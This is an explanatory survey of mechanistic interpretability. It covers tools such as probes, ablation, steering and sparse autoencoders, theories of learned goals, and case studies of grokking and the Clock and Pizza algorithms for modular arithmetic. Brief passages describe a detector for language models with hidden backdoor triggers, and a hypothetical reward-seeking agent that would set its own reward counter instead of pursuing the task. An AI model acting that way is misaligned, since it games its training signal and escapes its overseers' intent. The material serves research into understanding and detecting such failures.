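# Predictions from training tested by looking inside neural networks: case studies of learned algorithms, representations and goals

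## Predicting what a network learns from its training, and checking inside it

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose the training data, the architecture (the layout of the function), a score to improve and an optimizer, which sets the weights. The optimizer is nearly always some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. The score is called a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, write that we "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

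Some people argue that language models can only be matching surface statistics, since they are trained only to predict the next word. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reply that we can infer little from the training objective about how a model meets it. The first claim is a training-based prediction, meaning a claim about what a network has learned, inferred from its data, loss or reward, architecture and optimizer, without looking inside. A mechanistic finding is a claim about what the trained network computes, based on its weights, its activations (the numbers inside the network while it processes an input) and experiments that alter them. Mechanistic findings can be used to test training-based predictions.

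### Two ways to explain a learned structure

In 1984 the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon drew a distinction that applies here, between etiological explanations, which give a thing's causal history, and constitutive ones, which describe the parts and operations that make it up. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, illustrate it with the kidney, which regulates the concentration of blood plasma. An etiological explanation of this regulation describes how kidneys develop or how natural selection shaped them, while a constitutive one describes how the kidney's parts work together now. Biologists want both kinds of explanation, "from before and from within".

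Predicting what a network learns and checking inside it cannot replace each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanistic explanation requires knowing how a mechanism actually works, not merely how it might have worked. A prediction from training is an etiological argument run forwards, from known causes to a structure nobody has seen yet, so it can only suggest how the network might work.

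Suppose a programmer trains a small network to read a string of brackets and answer whether it balances, as `(())` does and `(()` doesn't. The programmer makes each unbalanced example by deleting one bracket from a balanced string. A theorist predicts that the network will learn the simple correct rule, because there are far too many strings to memorize and gradient descent favors simple rules. That rule is to keep a running total, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, and to answer yes if the total ends at zero and never drops below zero.

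Then someone looks inside the network and finds that it only checks whether the total ends at zero. Deleting one bracket always leaves a total of plus or minus one, so this rule gets every training example right. It also wrongly accepts `)(`. The theorist correctly predicted that the network would favor a simple rule over memorizing, but it learned a simpler rule than expected. Testing the network on `)(` would have exposed the mistake without interpretability, but only someone who had already thought of the simpler rule would have had reason to try it.

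Someone who studied only the finished network would see the half-rule but not know why it was there, or that adding strings like `)(` to the training data would probably remove it. Barez and colleagues report Naomi Saphra's argument that researchers who analyze only the final network can mistake both the function and the origin of what they find. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) borrows a similar division from the study of animal behavior, separating how a machine acquires a behavior from which internal mechanism causes it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also treats the theory of training and mechanistic interpretability as complementary, though it describes interpretability as still largely qualitative.

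### The tools

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every position in the text has a residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its output. Most of the tools below read or modify vectors like this one.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity from the activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of them. A probe trained on the bracket network could predict whether the running total ever dipped below zero. It might do very well because the activations contain that information, even if the network's answer doesn't depend on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method.

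It isn't a hypothetical worry. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) covers vision transformers that count the objects in an image. At the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the pieces of the image that contained the objects, yet swapping those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers it was the other way round: swaps flipped the answer where probes found little trace of the count. Another technique, amnesic probing, erases whatever a probe has found and then measures the damage. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts the result, which is that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the task depends on the information. So a probe shows that information is present, and only an intervention shows that the network uses it. (The same question hangs over Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in a board game.)

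Probes are still fine for detection, because a detector only has to flag the right inputs and doesn't have to explain anything. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for models with a hidden trigger that switches on bad behavior. Researchers built it by subtracting a model's average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. The prompts could be as generic as an assistant answering yes or no to "Are you doing something dangerous?" The detector separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

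Ablation, the crudest intervention, removes a component or sets it to zero to test what the network does without it. If the behavior collapses, the component mattered in some way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to conclude more than that. When researchers ablate attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that a head was doing nothing. A large effect can also mislead. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once because it upsets circuits further along, but a finch with a permanent lesion there recovers.

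Activation patching disrupts the network less. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. With the bracket network, one could copy the activations at a chosen spot from a run on `((()` into a run on `(())`. If the answer flips from yes to no, the activations at that spot affect the answer. The researcher then knows where to look, but not what the network does there. Hu and colleagues point out that results can also depend on which altered input and measure of success the researcher chooses.

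Steering changes a network's behavior by adding to or editing its activations while it runs, without retraining. Usually, the researcher picks a direction v and replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to get v is to subtract the average activation on prompts that a model answers from the average on prompts that it refuses. The best-known demonstration used a feature, a property that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and, as Beckmann and Queloz recount, set it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can drive behavior, but weaker evidence about what it does at ordinary strength. Barez and colleagues warn that steering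 can be brittle and can work through pathways largely unrelated to the normal mechanism.

Someone had to find the bridge feature first, and the tool for that was a sparse autoencoder. Researchers turned to these because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list. Training makes the following quantity small:

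‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt activation D(z). The right-hand term penalizes lists with many or large entries, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Ideally, each entry in the list corresponds to one feature that a person can name.

This approach still requires luck, though. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million entries, it performed like a model with a tenth of the training compute. The entries also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text tended to have no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chat transcripts did. Even a perfect list of entries would describe the activations but not the operations that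 the weights perform on them. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can also mislead, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an old feature, which then appears in the autoencoder as a new one. Barez and colleagues recommend treating such discoveries as hypotheses.

### Three predictions about learned goals

Predictions from training are most contentious when they concern goals. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching a door in a maze. During training, all the doors are red. What goal, if any, has the agent learned?

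One answer is that the trained agent values reward. A standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", which could suggest that the trained agent tries to maximize that signal. Training keeps whatever earns more reward, so the argument is that it should favor agents that seek reward. Training on varied tasks might strengthen this tendency, since reward is the one thing that solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. In a new maze, such an agent would set its own reward counter if it could, and ignore the doors.

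Hubinger and colleagues considered a different possibility, that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer. By their definition, an optimizer internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is optimized to keep water in, because a designer searched through possible caps, but it isn't an optimizer, because it does no searching itself. They call a trained network that is an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and its goal a mesa-objective, or internal objective. This objective need not be the reward, as long as pursuing it produced good results in training. An agent trained in mazes with red doors could have learned either "reach a door" or "reach something red". In new mazes with blue doors and red furniture, it would competently pursue whichever goal it had learned. Going for the furniture would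 be goal misgeneralization, which is competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training.

Why expect search at all? Their main argument is a small model of where effort pays. Suppose the environment comes in N varieties, each needing its own policy, and measure effort in bits, where one bit halves the remaining options. Training has P bits to spend. It can tune behavior directly, but must then spread the effort over all N varieties. Or it can spend f(x) bits building a network that does x bits of searching for itself, on whichever variety it meets. Each variety then gets

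(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Say that one bit of search costs 50 bits of training. With 1,000 varieties, those 50 bits would have bought 0.05 bits of tuning for each, so search wins easily. With ten varieties they would have bought 5 bits each, and search loses. Diverse environments should therefore favor search. Simplicity pushes the same way. For a long enough maze, a general method for finding paths takes less space to write down than the list of turns, so a strong preference for short programs could yield a solver for all mazes from training on just one.

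Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and they also give reasons why training might not produce search. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, don't need it. They expect a bundle of well-tuned heuristics instead when training uses far more computation than running the network does. Penalizing running time also makes search less likely, and gradient descent may never reach a search algorithm if a partly built one is useless.

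Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, rejected the reward-seeking answer in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and so "chisels" habits of computation into the agent. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can, training strengthens the computations that recognized the trash and moved the arm. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already there and helped choose the action. Turner also thinks the argument that training selects for reward-seeking proves too much, since the same reasoning would predict that humans pursue genetic fitness, which evolution selected for, and they mostly don't. And selecting for reward is, to exactly the same degree, selecting for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the door or reaching something red.

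*Shard Theory*, a research program about how training shapes learned values, builds on this picture. It predicts that an agent's goals will depend on context, because the agent learns several influences on its actions, called shards, which are each active in some situations and can conflict. The maze agent might have one shard that draws it towards nearby red things and another that draws it towards the kinds of places where doors used to be. In a maze with blue doors, its apparent goal would then change with its location, which we wouldn't expect if it had a single objective.

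The scope of Turner's argument is disputed. In a 2023 note, Turner restricted the essay to model-free policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust behavior directly from rewards without planning through a model of the world. The writer gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the exchange. In a later post, Turner also withdrew an argument that assumed agents know nothing about reward early in training. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so it could strengthen their existing thoughts about reward. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than Turner did in 2022, but still doesn't expect training to produce it spontaneously.

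These predictions can overlap. A network could search for plans with reward as its internal objective, and Turner expects a weak interest in reward alongside stronger values. Turner defines a reward optimizer by its choices alone, as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, whereas Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer entirely by its internal structure. Looking inside a network can therefore directly test their prediction and the prediction of contextual goals, but it gives only indirect evidence about whether an agent is a reward optimizer. All three predictions imply that the agent walks to the red door in the training mazes.

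### What makes a good test

Five questions apply to every case, from modular addition to fine-tuned language models:

1. Did anyone record the prediction before the finding?
2. How specific was it?
3. Did it follow from the training setup, or was it a hunch?
4. Could the finding have gone against it?
5. Did anyone show that the structure causes the behavior?

The date of a prediction matters because explanations based on training are easy to adjust once the result is known. After the half-rule has been found, anyone can argue that simplicity was bound to produce it. Turner's later post is a good example of how to record a prediction. It predicts that no published result will show reinforcement learning spontaneously producing a reward optimizer, and it defines the term: a system that chooses reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied contexts, without instructions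 or demonstrations to that effect, and that tries to influence the reward signal itself. It is hard to imagine a result that would contradict a vaguer prediction, such as "the network will learn something structured."

The question about hunches matters because a lucky guess isn't evidence about whether reasoning from training works. Many arguments in this area mix such reasoning with analogy. Hubinger and colleagues pair the formula above, which starts from features of the task, with a comparison to evolution that they call only an evocative analogy. Turner draws on what eating pizza does to people. If a prediction comes true, it's worth asking which part of the argument supported it.

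*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes falsifiability part of the definition of the field. In practice, loose terms can make a prediction hard to falsify. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that, without a precise general definition of an optimizer, it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one. The choice of tool can cause the same problem. If a researcher only trains a probe for dips below zero, its success will seem to confirm the full bracket rule even in a network that uses the half-rule. Hu and colleagues advise treating even the kind of object being sought, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis.

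They also separate causal relevance from causal role. If zeroing a component ruins the network's answers, the component is relevant, but many accounts of what it does would fit that result. To identify its role, one has to state the operation it supposedly performs and work out what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same. In the bracket network, the intervention is to erase the record of dips. The network will then start to accept `)(` if it uses the full rule, but its answers will stay the same if it uses the half-rule.

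## Modular addition: the algorithm recovered from a trained network

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. The sum a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. The best-studied version uses p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. A small transformer trains on about 30% of these pairs (some 3,830), and researchers test it on the rest.

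The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4, so the network can learn how the symbols relate only from the sums. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares this to filling in a Sudoku.

### Grokking and what people expected

Power and colleagues trained small transformers on many tables of this kind. In their most dramatic example, they trained a network on half the table for division mod 97. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half hardly rose until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They used the term grokking for a sharp rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before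 leaving for vacation.

The wait depended heavily on the amount of training data. On one task, removing one percentage point of the table from that data lengthened the wait by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, reduced the amount of data needed more than almost any other change tested. The networks failed to generalize on some tables. On x³ + xy² + y mod 97, they only memorized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

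Before the jump, the network behaves as if it had memorized a table of the training answers. We might expect this from training, since the transformer for p = 113 has over 200,000 weights, which is plenty of room for 3,830 answers, and once all of those are right, the training examples do little to change the weights further. But a table can't fully explain the network's behavior after the jump, because it has no entries for sums outside the training set.

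The other answer is that the network suddenly finds a general rule. Beren Millidge proposed a version of this in a January 2022 blog post. Many settings of the weights fit the training examples perfectly, and Millidge suggested that training moves randomly among them until it reaches one that also works for unseen sums. If that's right, there should be no steady progress towards the rule inside the network before the jump. Millidge published this before anyone had reported what such a network computes, and it could easily have turned out false.

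### The algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm from the weights of a one-layer transformer. The network takes a, b and an equals sign as input and produces a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The answer with the highest logit is the network's output.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*, because it works like an ordinary clock. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding the angles gives 420°. A full turn leads back to the same point, so 420° is the same position as 60°, which is 2 on the clock.

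The network represents each number by a point on a circle, meaning a cosine and a sine, and adds the angles using school trigonometry. Let w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k sets how many steps around the circle separate one number from the next. A clock has p = 12 and k = 1. The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). The embedding, which assigns a vector to each input symbol, does this.
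2. Multiply these together to get the point for the sum:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Score each candidate answer c by how closely its point lines up with the point for the sum:
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. Do this for several values of k and add up the scores.

For 8 + 6 on the clock, the first step gives (−0.5, −0.866) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6. The second gives a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.866, the point at 60°. In the third step, c = 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1, the highest possible. Its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

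The second step is the difficult one for a network, because it has to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this, since it scales one vector by an amount computed from others. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, two of the four attention heads did these multiplications and the other two amplified the sines and cosines.

The fourth step matters because, with only one value of k, the right answer gets the top score by a very small margin. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.998. To be confident in its answer with so small a gap, the network would have to multiply its scores by thousands, which takes large weights, and weight decay penalizes those. With a larger k, different wrong answers score close to 1. For example, with k = 14, answers that are wrong by 1 score just 0.71, but answers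 that are wrong by 8 score 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, and 113 is a full turn.

Different values of k have their near-ties in different places, so adding them up leaves the right answer well ahead. The network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Here are the scores for the right answer and three wrong ones, giving all five equal weight:

| Answer is wrong by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
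|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

An error of 16 gives the highest total of any wrong answer, so the correct answer's lead has grown from 0.002 to 2.4.

### The evidence

The first clue was that periodic patterns appeared throughout the network. A Fourier transform breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies, and here there are 56 possible frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding, only six frequencies had more than a negligible size, and later parts of the network used five of those. The attention patterns and the neurons' activity also rose and fell in regular waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted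 for over 85% of the variation in activity.

The weights also had the form the algorithm requires. The matrix that turns neuron activity into logits was almost entirely made up of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits, about 1.4 million values across all inputs.

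Nanda and colleagues then used ablation to test whether the network relies on this structure, which the evidence so far does not show. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing any one of the others did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. When they erased the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose from almost nothing to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.7).

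This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary ablation, because the proposed algorithm specifies exactly which parts should matter and which shouldn't. It's hard to think of another algorithm that would give the same pattern. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with different frequencies, three or four each. Every network trained with weight decay that learned to generalize also used this method. The fit was looser in some networks trained with dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training. In the worst of these, the cosine formula explained only 71 to 74% of the variance in the logits.

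### Three overlapping phases

Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues go back over the training run and measure how much of it was present at each point. They used two progress measures, which track a hidden change before it shows up in behavior:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies are left in its logits. It falls as the Clock algorithm improves.
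- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorized answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so this stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as it comes to depend on the algorithm.

For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training examples), the network was memorizing, so the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss while the restricted loss stayed high. From then until about epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss started to fall and the weights shrank, even though training and test loss were both flat. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation. In the last phase, cleanup, weight decay removed what was left of the memorized answers and the test loss suddenly dropped. Cleanup ended around epoch 14,000.

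The phases overlap. Memorization was already weakening during circuit formation, and the restricted loss kept falling during cleanup. Surprisingly, accuracy jumped only after most of the algorithm was in place. The leftover memorized answers add noise to the logits on unseen sums, and the algorithm can't determine the output until that noise is gone. Consistent with this, keeping only the key frequencies improved the network's accuracy during training.

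Training replaces a memorized solution that already gets every training example right. Nanda and colleagues suggest this is because memorizing requires more weight with every extra example, while the algorithm requires the same amount however many there are. With enough examples, weight decay should then favor the algorithm. Their other experiments mostly fit this explanation. Networks trained on 60% or more of the table generalized immediately, and those trained on 10 or 20% did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay or another form of regularization (anything that discourages overfitting), the excluded loss never rose and no circuit formed.

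However, Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step example. Nanda and colleagues speculate that optimizer instabilities can have the same effect as weight decay.

As Barez and colleagues report, Varma and colleagues gave a similar account in 2023, explaining grokking as competition between a memorizing circuit and a more efficient general one. They used it to predict two behaviors, which they then observed. In ungrokking, a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when it trains further on too few examples. In semi-grokking, the delayed rise in accuracy stops partway.

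### What was overturned and what nobody had predicted

These results are strong evidence against Millidge's random walk explanation. A network that found the rule by chance wouldn't improve steadily for thousands of epochs beforehand. Accuracy does jump, but the network starts learning the rule before then. Barak and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2022, when they proved that, on a different task, training steadily amplifies a hidden mechanism before performance improves.

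One weakness of the progress measures is that they rely on hindsight. To calculate them, a researcher has to know which frequencies the finished network will use, and these differ from run to run. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids this by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest. It gave broadly similar results, but they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

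Nobody had predicted the Clock algorithm. Power and colleagues had noticed that the numbers sometimes formed a circle when they plotted a network's output weights, and Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's coauthors, found the periodic activity by looking inside a trained network. Nanda then worked out the rest of the algorithm from the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to find waves just because they can represent modular addition, and some very similar networks use a different method, the Pizza algorithm. So even in hindsight, it isn't obvious that a network would use a circle for arithmetic that goes in circles. The Clock algorithm is an excellent mechanistic finding, but it didn't confirm any training-based prediction.

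### Structure that forms before accuracy rises

Research from 2026 supports the gradual account, and some of it suggests that the structure begins to form even earlier. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained a simpler network on addition mod 97, with one layer of 256 neurons and no attention. Swaroop saved a copy when the network first got 99% of its training examples right, at which point it got 0% of unseen sums right. Swaroop then found the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, along with its phase (where the wave starts), and replaced the weights with perfect waves of that frequency and phase. The rebuilt network got 85% of unseen sums right. Doing the same to random weights gave about 1%, the same as guessing.

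Swaroop also rebuilt networks that never grokked, which were trained with 30% of the labels replaced by wrong answers. The final networks averaged 0.4% accuracy on unseen sums, and their rebuilt versions averaged 95.8%. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already contains.

I would put it more cautiously:

 the weights already contained the right frequencies and phases, but the network wasn't yet using them to answer. The rebuilding gives every neuron equal strength, which the real network at that stage did not. When Swaroop kept the network's own strengths and biases, accuracy at the early checkpoint fell to between 37 and 63%. Like a probe, the method shows that information is present, not that it drives the output. It also assumes a particular relation between the phases, and failed completely on networks with one type of neuron (tanh) that followed a slightly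 different one. This makes it compatible with the finding of Nanda and colleagues that the key frequencies contribute little during memorization.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested a rival to the gradual account. On a strict reading of the "lazy-to-rich" theory of grokking, a network's features stay almost fixed while its last layer fits the training data, and start to change only when accuracy on unseen examples rises. Chou and colleagues measured how easily a linear boundary could separate the activations for different answers in modular addition with p = 113 and in two other tasks. Before accuracy on unseen examples began to rise, this separability had already made roughly 20 to 80% of its total improvement on training examples and 5 to 50% on unseen examples. So the features were already improving, though only slightly at the low end of that range.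 Meanwhile, the last layer was changing in ways that favored the training examples.

They also found that delayed rises in accuracy can be different phenomena. In a well-known example with handwritten digits, the features got worse at first, and the delay disappeared under standard training.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also divide grokking into memorization and two later stages, in which weight decay prunes the leftover noise and refines the waves. In their account, frequencies already compete within each neuron during memorization.

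*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) is the clearest demonstration that a network can keep learning while its training loss stays nearly flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 one-layer networks on addition mod 31, having decided before these runs to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout that period, every network got all its training examples right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to between 92 and 98%. The share of the neurons' activity that depended only on the sum a + b rose from about 2% to 12%. A new output layer, fitted to the same neurons using only the training examples, reached 90% accuracy on unseen sums more than 3,000 updates earlier than the network itself did.

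This is possible because the loss measures confidence as well as correctness. A network can get every training example right with modest confidence, and its loss can then stay flat while its features change. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that this can happen in networks with specially constructed starting weights. But their experiments used settings tuned on earlier runs and an unusual optimizer, whose steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is. In a one-layer transformer, the training loss fell by 7 to 10% while accuracy rose, unless they added a slowly shrinking multiplier to the outputs. Their work shows that features can keep changing while the loss stays flat, but not that this usually happens.

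A network can also generalize without memorizing first. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) used the same task as Nanda and colleagues, with p = 113 and 30% of the sums for training. Yildirim suspected that transformers have more freedom than the task needs and use it to memorize. One modified transformer kept every residual stream vector at a fixed length, and another attended equally to every input symbol. The long delay before generalization disappeared in both. In the fixed-length version, training and test accuracy rose together from the start, and the network still used Fourier circuits. When the task was to combine permutations of five objects, where the order of the inputs matters, the fixed-length version fitted the training examples perfectly but did not generalize within the training time allowed.

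## Modular arithmetic: can theory say which algorithm training will choose?

After researchers found the Clock algorithm in one network, it was natural to predict that other networks trained on modular addition would learn it too. This prediction is a case of the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together do one recognizable job. Researchers had proposed the hypothesis by 2020, when they found the same kinds of curve detectors in many image-recognition networks. The hypothesis matters because if every network solves a task in its own way, we can learn little about other networks by analyzing one small one.

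*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) splits the universality hypothesis into a strong and a weak version. Under the strong version, all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under the weak version, they share only the same principles, and how each network applies them is somewhat arbitrary. The weak version is harder to refute than the strong one because it depends on what counts as a principle.

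### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained two nearly identical transformers on addition mod 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the Clock algorithm. The other had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input, so the model couldn't use attention to multiply. It learned a different algorithm, which they named Pizza.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of two points on a circle, whereas the Pizza algorithm averages the points themselves. On an ordinary clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so their average lies inside the circle at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60°, the position of 2. The numbers 2 and 12 have the same sum, and their points, at 60° and 0°, have an average at 30°, which also doubles to 60°. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the center, and the lines for different sums divide the disc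 into slices.

A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs together. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can easily compute absolute values. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how trained networks do the doubling. Each neuron responds to the average point with its own phase shift φ and adds a wave with a shift of 2φ to the output. The sum over all neurons approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle, and the exact area is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)). They checked this account on another 150 transformers.

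For a candidate answer c, the two algorithms give these scores at each frequency:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the average point's distance from the center. For 8 and 6 on the clock, it is 0.87. For numbers on opposite sides, such as 8 and 2, it is zero. The averages for 8 + 2 and 9 + 3 are both at the center, so they can't be used to distinguish the two sums. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores, so the network needs other frequencies to compensate.

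The factor also provides a test. The score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the constant-attention network but hardly at all in the other network. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embedding, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula 75%. The network's accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

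Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Their explanation is that the Clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention supplies, while wider layers of neurons make the Pizza algorithm easier. This training-based explanation is plausible, but they gave it alongside the results.

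Many networks used neither method. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings that formed circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later analysis. So strong universality fails even for a single task with a fixed training set.

### Permutations and cosets

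Chughtai and colleagues tested universality on a family of related tasks. Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing when combined with another, and a way to undo each element. Another example is S₅, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks compute the combination ab of any two elements like this:

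1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹.

If c is the right answer, the last product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, ρ(a) can be a rotation by the angle wa. The trace is then 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case. The choice of frequencies in the Clock algorithm becomes a choice of irreducible representations in the general version, the basic representations from which all others are built.

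Their evidence was similar to that for the Clock algorithm. In a network trained on S₅, two irreducible representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(ab) for the larger representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, while removing the parts that the algorithm doesn't use did no harm. Networks trained on six other groups also seemed to fit the algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that weak universality held but strong universality didn't, since different runs used different representations.

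However, in the main group of neurons, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance in activity, while terms that depended on a alone or b alone accounted for 77%. The researchers suspected that these terms were a by-product of multiplying with ReLU neurons.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on shuffles of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. Addition mod 6 gives a simple example of cosets. The numbers 0 and 3 form a smaller group, because adding them in any combination gives 0 or 3. Shifting this pair by 1 gives {1, 4}, and by 2 gives {2, 5}. These three pairs are the cosets. If we know which pairs a and b are in, we know which pair a + b is in, which cuts the possible answers from six to two.

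One coset in S₅ is the set of all shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1. Stander and colleagues found neurons that test for sets like this. The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to some place j, and the second moves the card in some place i to place 1. The combined shuffle is in the coset only if i = j. One neuron adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 when i is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and subtracts the corresponding number for j, so the total is zero exactly when i = j.

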